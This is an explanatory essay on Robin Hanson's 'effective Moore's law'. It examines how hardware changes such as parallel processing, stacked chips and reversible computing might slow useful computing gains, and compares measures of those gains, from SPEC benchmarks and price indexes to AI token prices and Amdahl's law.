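# The effective Moore's law: how fast useful computing gains slow as hardware changes

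## What the effective Moore's law claims

The effective Moore's law is the rate at which improvements in computer hardware turn into economically useful capability. Moore's law ordinarily refers to the number of transistors on a chip doubling about every two years. The two rates can differ because doubling the transistors doubles their value only if someone can use the extra ones. The economist Robin Hanson used the phrase "effective Moore's law" in *Slowing Computer Gains*, a March 2013 post on his blog Overcoming Bias. He argued that the useful rate will fall in steps even while the underlying hardware improves steadily, but doubted that it would fall by more than a factor of four in fifty years.

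### Transistors, gates and Moore's two forecasts

A transistor is a switch in which one electrical signal controls whether another can pass. A few transistors wired together make a logic gate, a circuit that turns yes-or-no inputs into a single yes-or-no output. A NOR gate outputs yes only when all its inputs are no. According to Brooks in *The End of Moore's Law*, the first version of the guidance computer for the Apollo moon missions used 4,100 chips, each with a single NOR gate.

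Brooks, a roboticist, also explains why gates could shrink for so long. A gate only has to detect whether a voltage is present, so its size hardly matters. He compares the signal to a pile of sand on a table, which is still a pile after half the grains are removed, and the halving can continue until about one grain remains. Energy storage can't shrink in the same way, because half the atoms hold half the energy.

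Gordon Moore, then head of research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, made the original forecast in terms of cost. *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (Moore, 1965) explains that adding components to a chip spreads the cost of the silicon and the package over more of them, but past some point so many chips come out defective that the cost per component rises again. In 1965, the cost per component was lowest at about 50 components per chip. Moore expected that number to double every year and extrapolated to 65,000 by 1975. He had little data (Brooks counts four real data points in the graph), but the forecast held.

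The growth rate of a quantity is the yearly change in its natural logarithm, and its doubling time in years is ln 2 (about 0.693) divided by that rate. A quantity that doubles every year therefore has a growth rate of about 0.69, and one that doubles every two years has a rate of about 0.35.

Ten years later, Moore halved his forecast rate of growth, using reasoning similar to Hanson's but on a smaller scale. In *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975) split the roughly 65,000-fold growth since 1959 into its sources. Larger chips accounted for a factor of about 20 and finer lines for about 32, together 640. The remaining factor of about 100 came from what he called cleverness, meaning better circuit and device designs that wasted less of the surface. He expected the first two sources to continue but thought cleverness could add at most another factor of four, so he forecast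 a doubling every two years by the end of the decade.

Without cleverness, growth of 640-fold over sixteen years is a rate of 0.40 a year, or a doubling every 1.7 years, so losing cleverness alone accounts for most of the change to Moore's new figure. Moore predicted a slowdown factor of two, where the slowdown factor is an earlier growth rate divided by a later one. Growth could slow because one contributor ran out, without any problem in chip manufacture. Mollick (2006) cites the revision in arguing that the law's actual record doesn't fit well with its reputation as a stable yardstick for the industry.

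### Dennard scaling, and what users lost when it failed

Neither of Moore's forecasts was about speed. More transistors led to faster computers because of Dennard scaling, the rule that smaller transistors run faster at constant power per unit of chip area. Moore had noted in 1965 that shrinking a circuit would allow this, and Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974) worked out the scaling relationships in *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions*.

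If engineers shrink every dimension of a transistor to 0.7 of its former length and lower the voltage in the same proportion, twice as many transistors fit on the same area, and each can switch about 1.4 times as often. The energy of one switching event is proportional to the capacitance (the charge the transistor holds per volt) times the square of the voltage, so it falls to 0.7 × 0.7², or about 0.35 of its former value. With 1.4 times as many events per second, each transistor draws about half its former power. Since there are twice as many transistors, the heat from each square millimetre stays the same. Without scaling of this kind, adding transistors would eventually melt the chip (The Shape of Code, *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law*, 2026).

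Users could run their existing programs faster on each new machine without rewriting them. Scientific computing centres often retired their systems after three years because a replacement might be at least four times faster while using the same power, according to the Simons Foundation's *A Reckoning for Moore's Law*.

Clock frequency, the number of steps a processor takes per second, stopped climbing around 2005, after rising from about 5 megahertz in the IBM PC of 1981 to a few gigahertz. Very small transistors leak current even when switched off, so engineers could no longer lower the voltage in step with the dimensions. Faster switching then produced more heat than a fan could carry away. The National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) named power as the limiting constraint on further growth in single-processor performance. Transistors kept shrinking, and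 designers used the additional ones to put several processors, or cores, on each chip. The Simons Foundation reports that suppliers now often sell computing nodes with five years of support because buyers expect to keep them that long.

By the time Hanson wrote, transistor counts and the speed of ordinary programs were already no longer growing at the same rate. His post generalises from that divergence.

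### Three hardware revolutions

Hanson began by complaining that articles on the future of computer hardware were almost always about quantum computing, which he attributed to its glamour in universities. He thought special quantum processors might be worth using much further in the future, and that fully quantum machines were further off still. He expected a series of less glamorous changes to matter sooner, each making computers harder to design or program.

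Of these hardware changes, only the shift to parallel computing was already under way. When extra transistors are used to add processors, a program benefits only if a programmer has divided its work among them. That is harder than writing a single sequence of steps, and some work cannot be divided at all. Hanson concluded that there was "a real economic sense" in which hardware gains had already slowed.

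He expected manufacturers to turn to 3D chips, which stack layers of circuits, "within the next decade or so", meaning by the early 2020s, as they ran into limits on making features smaller. To get the full benefit of the layers, programmers might have to keep the relevant memory near each processor as well as write parallel programs. He inferred a second slowdown from the effort of building such chips and adapting to them.

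The largest change on his list is reversible computing. The energy a gate uses per operation has been falling for decades, and Hanson expected it to reach the Landauer limit, the thermodynamic minimum for erasing one bit of information. Ordinary gates erase bits as they work, so their energy use per operation can't fall below that limit. A reversible design keeps enough information to recover its inputs from its outputs, so it rarely needs to erase anything. But its gates save energy only by switching gradually, so some of the gain from smaller, faster gates must go to running them more slowly, and only the rest can go to more computation. The post gives two dates for this, "around 2035 or so" and later "about 2030 or so"; *A Future Of Pipes* keeps to 2035. Michael Frank, an engineer who designed reversible circuits, made a similar case in *Mike Frank on reversible computing*, an interview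 with Muehlhauser (2014). He said that the energy efficiency of ordinary designs must level off whatever devices they use.

Put together, these give Hanson's picture: "continued steady gains at the lowest levels", with a slower rate of economic gain after each revolution.

The first two steps leave a gap, because having to adapt does not by itself slow growth. If the world spent five years rewriting its software for parallel machines, gained nothing useful in the meantime, and then benefited from each new chip as fully as before, useful capability would stay five years behind where it might have been but grow as fast as ever. The growth rate stays lower only if every further doubling of the hardware brings new difficulty. That is plausible for parallel computing, since dividing a job among 64 processors is a new and usually harder problem than dividing it among 32. It is much less obvious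 for 3D chips, because a program written to use nearby memory might work on taller stacks with little change. Reversible computing is the clearest case of a lasting slowdown, because the split between speed and energy applies to every later improvement in the gates.

Hanson does not discuss the distinction, and he cites no measurements of the slowdown he thought had already happened. One commenter on the post had looked for a good source on parallel computing slowing economic gains and found only ambiguous material. The commenter suggested that expectations might just be coming down from a level that had been too high.

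### The factor of four

Overall, Hanson doubts that the effective rate will "slow down by more than a factor of four over the next half century". He gives no data or calculation for the number. It is his guess at an upper bound, so a slowdown by a factor of two or three would be consistent with it.

The bound applies to the rate of growth, and a small change in that rate compounds into a large difference in the level. The table starts from a two-year doubling time and shows the effect of several slowdown factors, each applied from the first day.

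| Slowdown factor | Growth rate per year | Doubling time | Gain over 50 years | Time for 25 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no slowdown) | 0.35 | 2 years | 34 million-fold | 50 years |
| 1.6 | 0.22 | 3.2 years | 55,000-fold | 79 years |
| 2 | 0.17 | 4 years | 5,800-fold | 100 years |
| 2.5 | 0.14 | 5 years | 970-fold | 126 years |
| 4 | 0.09 | 8 years | 76-fold | 200 years |

At the old pace, computing capability would double 25 times in fifty years. At the slowest pace that Hanson thought likely, it would double just over six times, leaving computers about 440,000 times less capable than under the old trend. The phrase "no worse than a factor of four" therefore describes the slowdown in the doubling rate, not how good computers will be in 2063.

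Hanson preferred to express the same claim as a delay. He wrote that whatever might have happened in 50 years of steady Moore's law is "pretty likely to happen within 200 years". The bottom row of the table shows this as 25 doublings at eight years each. The calculation is pessimistic in one respect, because the slowdowns arrive in steps and growth before the last step is faster than the table assumes. But it also optimistically extends his bound, which covers only the first 50 years, to the full 200.

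A harder problem in testing the claim is that Hanson never says which earlier rate the slowdown is measured against. He may mean the pace before 2005, when Dennard scaling still worked, since he makes the comparison with Moore's law continuing "steadily" and counts parallel computing as the first of the slowdowns. But "over the next half century" suggests a comparison with the pace in 2013, when that first slowdown had already happened. Suppose, purely for illustration, that useful gains had doubled every two years before 2005 and every three years by 2013. A factor of four then permits a doubling time of eight years on the first reading and twelve on the second, and 25 doublings at twelve years each take 300 years.

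The choice of baseline also changes how much each revolution can slow growth. Slowdown factors multiply, so if all three revolutions share a factor of four equally, each slows growth by the cube root of four, about 1.6, and the doubling time goes from two years to 3.2, then 5, then 8. If the baseline is 2013, only 3D chips and reversible computing remain, and each may slow growth by a factor of two.

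Hanson made a milder claim about brain emulation, which means running a computer model of a particular brain in enough detail to reproduce its behaviour. He doubted that the relevant computing gains would slow by much more than a factor of two. A twofold slowdown would make 50 years of gains take about 100. Brains do many things at once and keep their memory close to where they use it, so an emulation should already suit parallel processors and stacked chips. It would still have to adapt to reversible computing.

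If that is the reasoning, it may show how Hanson weighted the steps, though he never states the weights. Reversible computing would account for a factor of about two. If the baseline is the pace before 2005, parallel computing and 3D chips would together account for the other factor of two, or about 1.4 each if they share it equally. On the later baseline, 3D chips would account for all of it.

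## How to measure useful gains in computing

Hanson gave no unit for his effective rate, so anyone testing it has to choose one. The simplest measures count what a chip contains, and the broadest estimate the value of what people do with it. Broader measures are closer to usefulness, but they are also affected by things other than hardware, such as better software, larger budgets and chip makers' profit margins.

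### Transistors and operations

A transistor count is the number of transistors on a chip, or on each square millimetre of it. It doesn't measure their speed, power use or price, or whether any program uses them. The count also depends on the manufacturer's definitions. *Measuring Moore's Law* (Flamm, 2021) reports that for many chips designed before 2010, Intel published both the number of transistors and the chip's area, so outsiders could calculate the real density. Intel later switched to a formula that averages the densities of two standard circuits. Flamm objects that the formula ignores the extra space that wiring takes up, so published density can rise faster than the density of the chips on sale.

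Operations per second come closer to what users notice. The peak rate is the clock frequency multiplied by the number of operations per clock step and the number of cores, but a program reaches it only by keeping every part of the chip busy. Benchmarks instead time actual programs. Those from the Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC), a non-profit organisation, include video compression, gene-sequence searches and weather prediction. Flamm used SPEC results to estimate how much Intel's desktop processors improved each year.

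| Period | One program, whole-number arithmetic | One program, fractional arithmetic | Several copies, whole-number | Several copies, fractional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1995–2000 | 58% | 64% | 62% | 72% |
| 2000–2004 | 33% | 34% | 47% | 40% |
| 2005–2012 | 17% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 2013–2016 | 17% | 24% | 24% | 25% |

In the first column, the doubling time rises from 1.5 years to 2.4 and then to 4.4. The last two columns come from tests that simultaneously run several copies of a program that don't need to communicate with each other. That is close to the best case for a chip with many cores, and improvement still slowed to about 25 percent a year.

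A benchmark score measures performance only on the programs in its suite, and it leaves out price. Flamm found that a handful of characteristics, such as clock frequency and number of cores, account for 99 percent of the variation in scores between processors, but their importance varies greatly from one benchmark to another. Two people who buy the same new processor can therefore see very different gains, and an average score may not reflect either one's gain.

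### Gray's series of computing per dollar

Price-performance is performance divided by price. The longest series here comes from *What Next?* (Gray, 1999), the text of Jim Gray's Turing Award lecture. Gray multiplied a machine's operations per second by the number of bits in each operation, then divided by the price of the system over three years to get bit-operations per second per dollar.

Gray saw three growth curves in price-performance. From 1890 to 1960, before transistors, it doubled about every seven years. It doubled every 2.3 years between 1955 and 1985, when designers built computers from discrete electronic components. After 1985, when they could put very large numbers of transistors on one chip, it doubled every year. The corresponding growth rates are about 0.10, 0.30 and 0.69 a year. At those rates, price-performance rose roughly a thousandfold in the first seventy years and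 16,000-fold in the fourteen years from 1985 to 1999.

Counting bits is a way to compare machines that handle numbers of different sizes. An operation on 32-bit numbers counts for four times as much as one on 8-bit numbers. That makes sense for someone who needs the longer numbers, but a user whose work fits into 8 bits gains nothing from the difference. The measure also leaves out the time programmers spend adapting their work to a new machine, which Hanson's argument depends on.

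Elsewhere in the lecture, Gray attributes the one-year doubling to hardware improving by 60 percent a year and software by 40 percent, which together multiply performance by 1.6 × 1.4, or 2.24. But a better program does not make a machine carry out more bit-operations per second, so software should not affect the series. Gray doesn't reconcile this breakdown with his measure. If the breakdown is right, hardware alone doubled every 1.5 years.

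The SPEC scores provide a rough check. They show that single-program performance grew by 58 to 64 percent a year in the late 1990s. The scores don't account for price, so if machines also got cheaper, price-performance must have grown faster than performance. For that period, these numbers support only a rough estimate of the hardware doubling time, between one year and a year and a half.

### Price indexes and the disputed slowdown

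Economists address the same question by measuring how fast the price of a chip of a given quality falls. Flamm calculates that the official US producer price index for microprocessors fell by about 50 percent a year from 1995 to 2004, 11 percent a year from late 2007 to late 2011, and 3 percent a year from then until early 2015.

In *How Fast Are Semiconductor Prices Falling?*, Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2017) argue that most of this slowdown is measurement error. They estimate that prices fell 42 percent a year from 2009 to 2013, compared with 6 percent in the official index.

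Their explanation starts with the official method, the matched-model index. Statisticians compare the price of each chip with the price of the identical chip in the previous period, and average the changes. Suppose Intel sells a chip for $300 and a year later releases one twice as fast at the same price, without cutting the price of the old one. The index stays flat because no individual chip has become cheaper, although a buyer now gets twice the performance for the same money.

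Every desktop processor that Intel introduced in 2000 and 2001 had its list price cut within four quarters. The share with such a cut fell to about 60 percent for chips introduced between 2004 and 2009, and then to about 20 percent for later chips. Byrne and colleagues can't tell whether Intel really stopped cutting prices or gave its large customers discounts that the list didn't show.

They instead used a hedonic index, a regression that estimates how price depends on quality across all the chips in a sample and how much less a buyer pays for the same quality a year later. They measured quality by SPEC score alone and used only list prices from each chip's first four quarters, which they expected to be the most reliable.

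Flamm also built a hedonic index from Intel's list prices, but controlled for many characteristics, including clock frequency, cores, memory and power consumption. His index falls by 50 percent a year from late 2001 to early 2004 and by only 3.5 percent a year from late 2010 to mid-2014. It is consistent with the official index for the most recent years.

The choice of controls seems to matter most. Byrne and colleagues argue that buyers care about performance, and that technical characteristics predicted performance poorly once clock frequencies stopped rising and Intel found other ways to speed up its chips. Flamm replies that characteristics also affect the cost of making a chip, so they influence its price even if the SPEC performance score captures everything buyers want. In a simulated market where the true price fell by $10, a regression that controlled only for speed found a fall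 of $75. He also cites a 2017 replication by Sawyer and So, who kept the restriction to early prices but controlled for characteristics as well as the SPEC score, and found a much smaller recent price decline.

Hidden discounts are harder to rule out. Flamm compared list prices with the prices of 163 processor models at internet retailers between 2000 and 2010 and found no change in the relationship between the two after 2006. Byrne and colleagues responded to an earlier version of this test by pointing out that Intel could discount to large computer makers without affecting retailers.

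A cruder method, which avoids the regressions, is to divide price by performance. Byrne and colleagues report that the average list price of newly introduced chips fell by 11 percent a year from 2000 to 2013, with no sign of a late slowdown. SPEC performance rose by about 41 percent a year from 2000 to 2004 and 29 percent a year from 2004 to 2013. Price per unit of performance therefore fell by about 37 percent a year in the earlier period and 31 percent in the later one. This calculation relies on the disputed list prices and assumes that a chip with twice the score is worth exactly twice as much, which may not be true. Still, it suggests only a modest slowdown within those years, which makes the near-standstill in the official index hard to accept.

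Even a perfect price index would be an uncertain guide to technology, because prices include profit margins. *Why Are Semiconductor Price Indexes Falling So Fast?* raises the possibility that changes in Intel's margins explain part of the rapid earlier declines. Margins may later have had the opposite effect, since Flamm describes a determined and apparently successful campaign by Intel to raise them from 2010. Aizcorbe, Oliner and Sichel advise caution about linking chip prices or costs to the pace of technology "even over moderately long periods".

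The low estimates of price decline are therefore compatible with faster technical progress, but the high ones raise a puzzle. According to Newswise's *New Study Suggests That Rapid Innovation in Semiconductors Provides Hope*, Byrne and colleagues asked why, if processor prices had fallen so fast, computer prices had not fallen at a similar rate. They suspected that the official price index for computers also had measurement problems.

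### The price of a finished task

Buyers ultimately want a sorted list or a processed payment, and these can be priced directly. Gray reported that sorting speed and the amount of sorting a dollar bought had both doubled every year for fifteen years. He put the cost of processing a transaction in a large database at about a millionth of a dollar, low enough for advertising to pay for free access to internet servers.

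A task price covers the whole system, including the processor, memory, disks and software. It also reflects how hard new hardware is to use, since cores that a program can't use don't lower the cost of running it. It therefore fits Hanson's claim well, except that it mixes two sources of improvement. Hardware gains let the same program run faster or more cheaply on a new machine, while algorithmic gains produce the same result with fewer operations and so help on old machines too.

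Running new programs on old machines can distinguish algorithmic gains from hardware gains. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, cite such an experiment in chess. IBM's Deep Blue, which examined 200 million positions a second, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in the late 1990s. According to the experiment, a modern chess program could have played as well on a single ordinary 1994 computer, an improvement due entirely to better algorithms. Old chess programs also play much better on modern computers, and that improvement comes from hardware.

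Gains from hardware can't always be separated cleanly from gains from better methods, because some methods are useless until the hardware can run them. In the late 1970s, oil companies' geologists knew the equations for modelling rock in three dimensions from reflected sound waves, but had too little computing power to solve them in complex cases. Three-dimensional modelling became possible by 1982, and it required both the hardware and the method.

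For AI models, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, estimated how fast the price of a fixed level of performance falls. Companies charge for access to a language model by the token, a short piece of text. The researchers collected the lowest available token prices from April 2024 to October 2025 and multiplied them by the number of tokens each model used to complete a benchmark, which gave the cost of running it. The token count matters because newer models often write long chains of reasoning, so a model with cheaper tokens can still cost more to use. The researchers then regressed the logarithm of the cost on the benchmark score and the date. Their main estimates leave out any model that an earlier one beat on both price and score.

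| Benchmark | Yearly fall in price at a fixed score | 90 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 |
| Mock AIME (competition mathematics) | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32 |

The third interval includes the possibility of no progress, since the estimate rests on 13 observations.

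To isolate the algorithmic part, Gundlach and colleagues used open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because competition between providers should keep the price of using them near the cost of the hardware. Those prices fell 4.6-fold a year on the science questions and 4.7-fold on the mathematics. The researchers then removed the hardware gain, a 30 percent yearly fall in cost according to a series by the research group Epoch AI. They attribute the remaining factor of about three a year to algorithms. On a logarithmic scale, hardware accounts for slightly less than a quarter of the fall.

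The factor of three includes everything except the assumed hardware trend, and it depends heavily on which models enter the regression. With all the open-weight observations for the science questions, instead of only the best combinations of price and score, the price fell by a factor of just 1.2 a year, less than the hardware trend alone should have produced. Gundlach and colleagues think many of the excluded models were built for other purposes, such as speed. Prices also fell much faster for high scores than for low ones, by about 31-fold a year in the top band of the science benchmark and 1.7-fold in the bottom band.

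The price of a fixed AI capability could fall threefold every year even if chips stopped improving. A forecaster who used that price to measure the effective Moore's law would see no slowdown in hardware.

Measuring gains on a fixed task can also mislead because people move on to harder tasks. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the benchmarks stayed flat or rose as developers built larger models that reasoned for longer. Users' bills did not fall even though old capabilities were getting cheaper.

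### From computing power to results

The last possible measure is the value of the result itself. Thompson and colleagues estimated how results improved with computing power in two games and three fields of wider economic importance.

| Field | Measure of results | Gain from ten times the computing | Variation explained | Data points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Elo rating | 242 points | 88% | 31 |
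| Go | Elo rating | 246 points | 49% | 104 |
| Weather forecasting | Error in predicted temperature, 3 to 7 days ahead | About a third of a degree Fahrenheit | 73–94% | 18–22 |
| Protein folding | Match with the real structure, from 0 to 100 | 6.7 points | 87% | 5 |
| Oil exploration (BP) | Share of exploratory offshore wells that find oil or gas | 43 percentage points | 85% | 33 |

In every field, a straight line fits the relationship between results and the logarithm of computing power. If $U$ is the result, $C$ the computing power, and $a$ and $b$ are constants, then

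$$U = a + b\log_{10} C.$$

Each multiplication of $C$ by ten adds the same amount, $b$, to the result. In chess, for example, if each player has ten possible moves, looking one move further ahead multiplies the number of positions to examine by ten, so looking four moves ahead means examining 10,000 positions and looking six ahead means a million. Similarly, doubling the resolution of a weather model in all three dimensions takes about eight times the computing.

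Now let computing power grow at a constant rate $g$, so that $C = C_0e^{gt}$ after $t$ years. Substituting this into the first equation gives

$$U = a + b\log_{10} C_0 + \frac{bg}{\ln 10}\,t.$$

The result improves linearly, by $bg/\ln 10$ each year. In chess, computing power grew by 38 percent a year, or 0.14 powers of ten. At 242 Elo points per power of ten, the predicted gain is 34 points a year, close to the 37.6 that Thompson and colleagues observed.

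The yearly gain shrinks by the same factor as the growth rate of computing power. If that rate falls to a quarter of its earlier value, the yearly gain also falls to a quarter, or about 8.5 points. Even without a slowdown, the result grows by a smaller percentage each year, because the same gain in points is added to a larger total.

This conclusion depends on the unit. Elo ratings are logarithmic, with a lead of 400 points corresponding to odds of ten to one. A gain of 242 points therefore multiplies the odds against a fixed opponent by about four. Measured in odds, each tenfold increase in computing power brings the same fourfold improvement, so steady exponential growth in computing power produces steady exponential growth in results. If computing power doubles every two years, the odds double about every 3.3 years.

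Gains can also be measured in money. Thompson and colleagues cite an estimate that weather forecasts are worth $31.5 billion a year to the US economy, but each further third of a degree of accuracy may not add the same amount. A farmer deciding whether to harvest before a frost may gain a lot from one improvement and nothing from the next. Thompson and colleagues also use an estimate that an offshore well costs $650 million on average, so a higher drilling success rate is worth a great deal, but that rate cannot exceed 100 percent.

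Thompson and colleagues also fitted a power law, the form economists usually assume, in which results are proportional to computing power raised to some exponent. The exponents were between 0.02 and 0.11. With an exponent of 0.05, the result would double every forty years if computing power doubled every two. Neither form clearly fits better. The logarithmic form explains more of the variation in chess (88 percent against 80) and the power law explains more in Go (63 percent against 49), although comparing percentages across different units is only a rough test.

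Computing power may not have caused all of the 49 to 94 percent of the improvement that it "explains". Algorithms also improved steadily over the same decades, and a regression on computing power alone attributes any such parallel progress to computing power. Thompson and colleagues say that their estimates implicitly include the algorithmic changes needed to use more computing. For evidence of causation, they rely on engineers' experiments. US government forecasters, for example, can run a one-hour calculation for two hours to see whether a computer twice as fast would improve the forecast. Such tests show that more computing helps, but they don't establish how much of the historical gain it caused.

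The evidence is much weaker in some fields than in others. For protein folding, Thompson and colleagues went through about 200 papers and found usable computing figures for only five programs. Their oil result comes from one company because they excluded three others whose data were sparse or suspicious.

The oil estimates are also hard to reconcile with each other. For a given amount of computing, drilling success at BP supposedly falls by 14 percentage points a year as companies use up the easy sites. Each tenfold increase in computing power supposedly adds 43 points, but BP's computing power grew by only about 0.23 powers of ten a year, which should add about 10 points. Success would then fall by about four points a year, or 80 points over two decades, which is barely possible because the rate would have to start at 80% or higher. Computing power and the difficulty of drilling both rose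 steadily, so the regression probably can't separate their effects precisely.

These organisations also spent more, which is a further problem for a forecast about hardware. According to Thompson and colleagues, every field had long periods in which costs rose by orders of magnitude. Part of the improvement in weather forecasts and chess ratings came from buying more hardware, and some of it would have happened without any progress in chips.

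### Choosing a measure and a baseline

A workable rule is to choose the measure closest to the outcome of interest and hold constant everything the question isn't about. Someone forecasting how much computation a research budget will buy in 2035 needs price-performance, preferably measured on programs similar to those the researchers will run. Someone forecasting what it will cost to translate a book needs the price of that task at a fixed quality, with algorithmic gains included. Someone predicting how accurate weather forecasts will be in the next decade needs the relationship between computing and forecast error, and a separate assumption about spending.

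Hanson's claim concerns gains from hardware, so the best test is the price of completing a fixed set of tasks at a fixed quality, excluding gains from better algorithms. Programmers should be free to adapt their software to parallel processors or stacked chips, since otherwise the test would miss most of what new hardware can do. But the price should include the cost of adapting, because that cost is why Hanson expects a slowdown. No series described here meets all these conditions. Price-performance on benchmark programs comes closest, but its main omission is the cost of rewriting software.

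The baseline should use the same measure and the same kind of work as the later period. Comparing transistor counts before 2005 with program speeds afterwards would produce an apparent slowdown just by changing the unit. The baseline should also cover several generations of hardware, and the forecaster should fix it before looking at the later data, because the historical pace varied so much. Flamm notes that new generations of chip manufacturing arrived about every three years until the mid-1990s and then about every two, so the years around 2000 were unusually fast. Gray's figures show a doubling every 2.3 years from 1955 to 1985 and every year after that. A forecaster who used the later pace as the baseline would count a return to the earlier pace as a 2.3-fold slowdown, which is more than half of Hanson's factor of four.

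## Parallel computing and the serial part of programs

Of Hanson's three hardware changes, only the shift to parallel computing has a long record. Larus (2009), in *Spending Moore's Dividend*, reports that ordinary one-step-at-a-time programs sped up by 40 to 50 percent a year over the thirty years to 2004. That year Intel cancelled its high-performance single-processor projects and joined other chip makers in putting several processors on each chip (Hennessy, Patterson and Kozyrakis, 2026, *Fundamentals of Quantitative Design and Analysis*, the opening chapter of *Computer Architecture*).

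### Why one fast processor became several

Besides the heat problem that followed the failure of Dennard scaling, designers were running out of instruction-level parallelism. A processor can carry out several instructions from one program at once if none of them needs another's result. To find enough of these instructions, it has to guess which way the program will go at branches, where the next step depends on a result it doesn't have yet. Wrong guesses waste energy, and they become harder to avoid as the processor works past more branches. With 15 branches, it has to guess each one correctly 99.3 percent of the time for all 15 guesses to be right 90 percent of the time.

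Several slower processors can do more work than one fast one for the same heat. A processor's power is roughly proportional to its frequency times the square of its voltage. If designers lower both to 80 percent, each processor draws 0.8 × 0.8², or about half, of its former power. Two of them then produce about as much heat as the original and can do 1.6 times as much work, provided the program can use both.

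To use several processors at once, a programmer has to find pieces of work that don't depend on each other, distribute them and combine the results. To add a billion numbers, for example, each processor can sum its own part of the list, and one then adds the partial sums. Errors can occur when processors share data. Suppose two processors both read a running total of 100. One adds 5 and writes 105, then the other adds 7 to the 100 it read earlier and writes 107, so the 5 is lost. Programmers prevent this by making processors take turns, but some may then have to wait.

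Some problems need a different method to run well on many processors. The National Research Council gives sorting as an example: quicksort suits a single processor and mergesort suits many. Most software used the single-processor method, so someone who failed to split up an existing program could wrongly conclude that the problem itself was serial. Image processing is easy to divide because the same operation applies to many separate blocks. Programs in which every step depends on the state left by the previous one are much harder to divide.

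Larus cites Kathy Yelick, a computer scientist at Berkeley, who has found that each tenfold increase in the number of processors requires a major redesign of parallel code. If the number doubles every two years, programmers face a redesign about every six and a half years. This repeated work could make Hanson's slowdown permanent. But one team can sometimes do the work for everyone else. Google's MapReduce library, for example, divides a job among many computers, and its users can write their part almost as if there were only one.

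### The record of single-processor speed

Hennessy and colleagues chart scores on the SPEC integer benchmarks from 1978 to about 2022. The table below lists their yearly improvements, and its other columns are calculated from those figures.

| Period | Yearly improvement | Growth rate | Doubling time | Slowdown factor relative to 1986–2003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1978–1986 | 25% | 0.22 | 3.1 years | – |
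| 1986–2003 | 52% | 0.42 | 1.7 years | 1 |
| 2003–2011 | 23% | 0.21 | 3.3 years | 2.0 |
| 2011–2015 | just under 12% | 0.11 | 6.1 years | 3.7 |
| Since 2015 | 9% | 0.09 | 8.0 years | 4.9 |

The first two rows average 43 percent a year, which agrees with Larus's range, but the average doesn't show the large acceleration in the mid-1980s. The latest pace is slower than the pace before 1986 by a factor of only 2.6.

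The previous edition of the textbook put performance growth after 2015 at 3.5 percent a year. Patterson, who co-wrote it, said in 2018 that microprocessor performance had improved by only 3 percent in the previous year. With several more years of data, the estimate is 9 percent a year.

Even 9 percent may be too high for a single processor, because the best scores since 2007 have come from systems with automatic parallelization. In these systems, the compiler (the program that translates code into machine instructions) spreads some of the work over several cores. At first this made little difference to the scores. *A Look Back at Single-Threaded CPU Performance* (Preshing, 2012) removed its effect and still found growth of 21 percent a year after 2004. Preshing did the calculation because other estimates seemed too low to him, including one of about 5 percent from Bill Dally of Nvidia, which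 sold parallel processors.

Performance growth slowed less for average machines than for the fastest ones. The Shape of Code's *Relative performance of computers since the 1990s* (2026) fits a trend to all the desktop-class results for each version of the SPEC whole-number benchmark. Yearly growth was about 26 percent for the 1992 and 1995 versions, 14 percent for the 2000 and 2007 versions, and 10.5 percent for the 2017 version. The slowdown factor is about 2.3, less than half the textbook's, mostly because the average machine had improved more slowly before the slowdown. According to the post, the gains since 2007 came from faster memory, larger caches (small, fast memories on the chip) and, for some programs, additional cores.

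Apple has recently done better than either trend. Its single-core scores on Geekbench, a consumer benchmark, almost doubled between the M1 of November 2020 and the M5 of late 2025, or about 15 percent a year, according to PC Gamer's *Apple announces new M5 chip with double the per-core performance* (2025). This is one company's record on one benchmark, but the M5 also outscored its rivals. In Tom's Hardware's *Apple M5 chip smashes Snapdragon X2 Elite in early single-thread benchmarks*, its single-core score is about a quarter higher than that of AMD's fastest desktop chips and a third higher than that of Intel's Core Ultra 9 285K.

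### Amdahl's law

The computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out in 1967 that the serial part of a program limits what additional processors can do for it. Let $s$ be the serial fraction, the share of the work that one processor must do alone, and $n$ the number of processors. If the whole job takes one hour on one processor, the serial part still takes $s$ hours on $n$ processors, and the rest takes $(1-s)/n$. The speedup is therefore

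$$\text{speedup} = \frac{1}{s + (1-s)/n}.$$

The speedup cannot exceed $1/s$, however large $n$ becomes, so a program that is 5 percent serial can run at most 20 times as fast.

Growth slows long before the program reaches the limit. The table shows the gain from each doubling of processors when $s$ is 0.05. The slowdown factor is the growth rate with no serial work divided by the actual rate, or $\ln 2$ divided by the natural logarithm of the gain.

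| Processors | Speedup | Gain from the last doubling | Slowdown factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5.9 | 1.70 | 1.3 |
| 16 | 9.1 | 1.54 | 1.6 |
| 32 | 12.5 | 1.37 | 2.2 |
| 64 | 15.4 | 1.23 | 3.4 |
| 128 | 17.4 | 1.13 | 5.7 |
| 256 | 18.6 | 1.07 | 10.4 |

If chip makers double the number of processors every two years, the program's speed at first doubles almost as often. By the time they go from 32 to 64 processors, the program is improving so slowly that doubling its speed at that rate would take nearly seven years.

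Differentiating the logarithm of the speedup with respect to the logarithm of $n$ gives a general rule for the slowdown factor at any point:

$$\text{slowdown factor} = 1 + \frac{sn}{1-s}.$$

The second term is proportional to $n$, so it doubles each time the number of processors doubles. The factor reaches four at 57 processors for a program that is 5 percent serial, and at about 300 for one that is 1 percent serial.

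For a fixed task, the slowdown from parallel computing starts small and keeps getting worse. This does not fit Hanson's description of a discrete step, after which growth continues at a lower but steady rate. Improvement in the individual processors eventually stops the slowdown from worsening, because it speeds up the serial part too. If the processors continue to improve by 9 percent a year, the program's speed will double at least every eight years, which by coincidence is a factor of four slower than doubling every two years.

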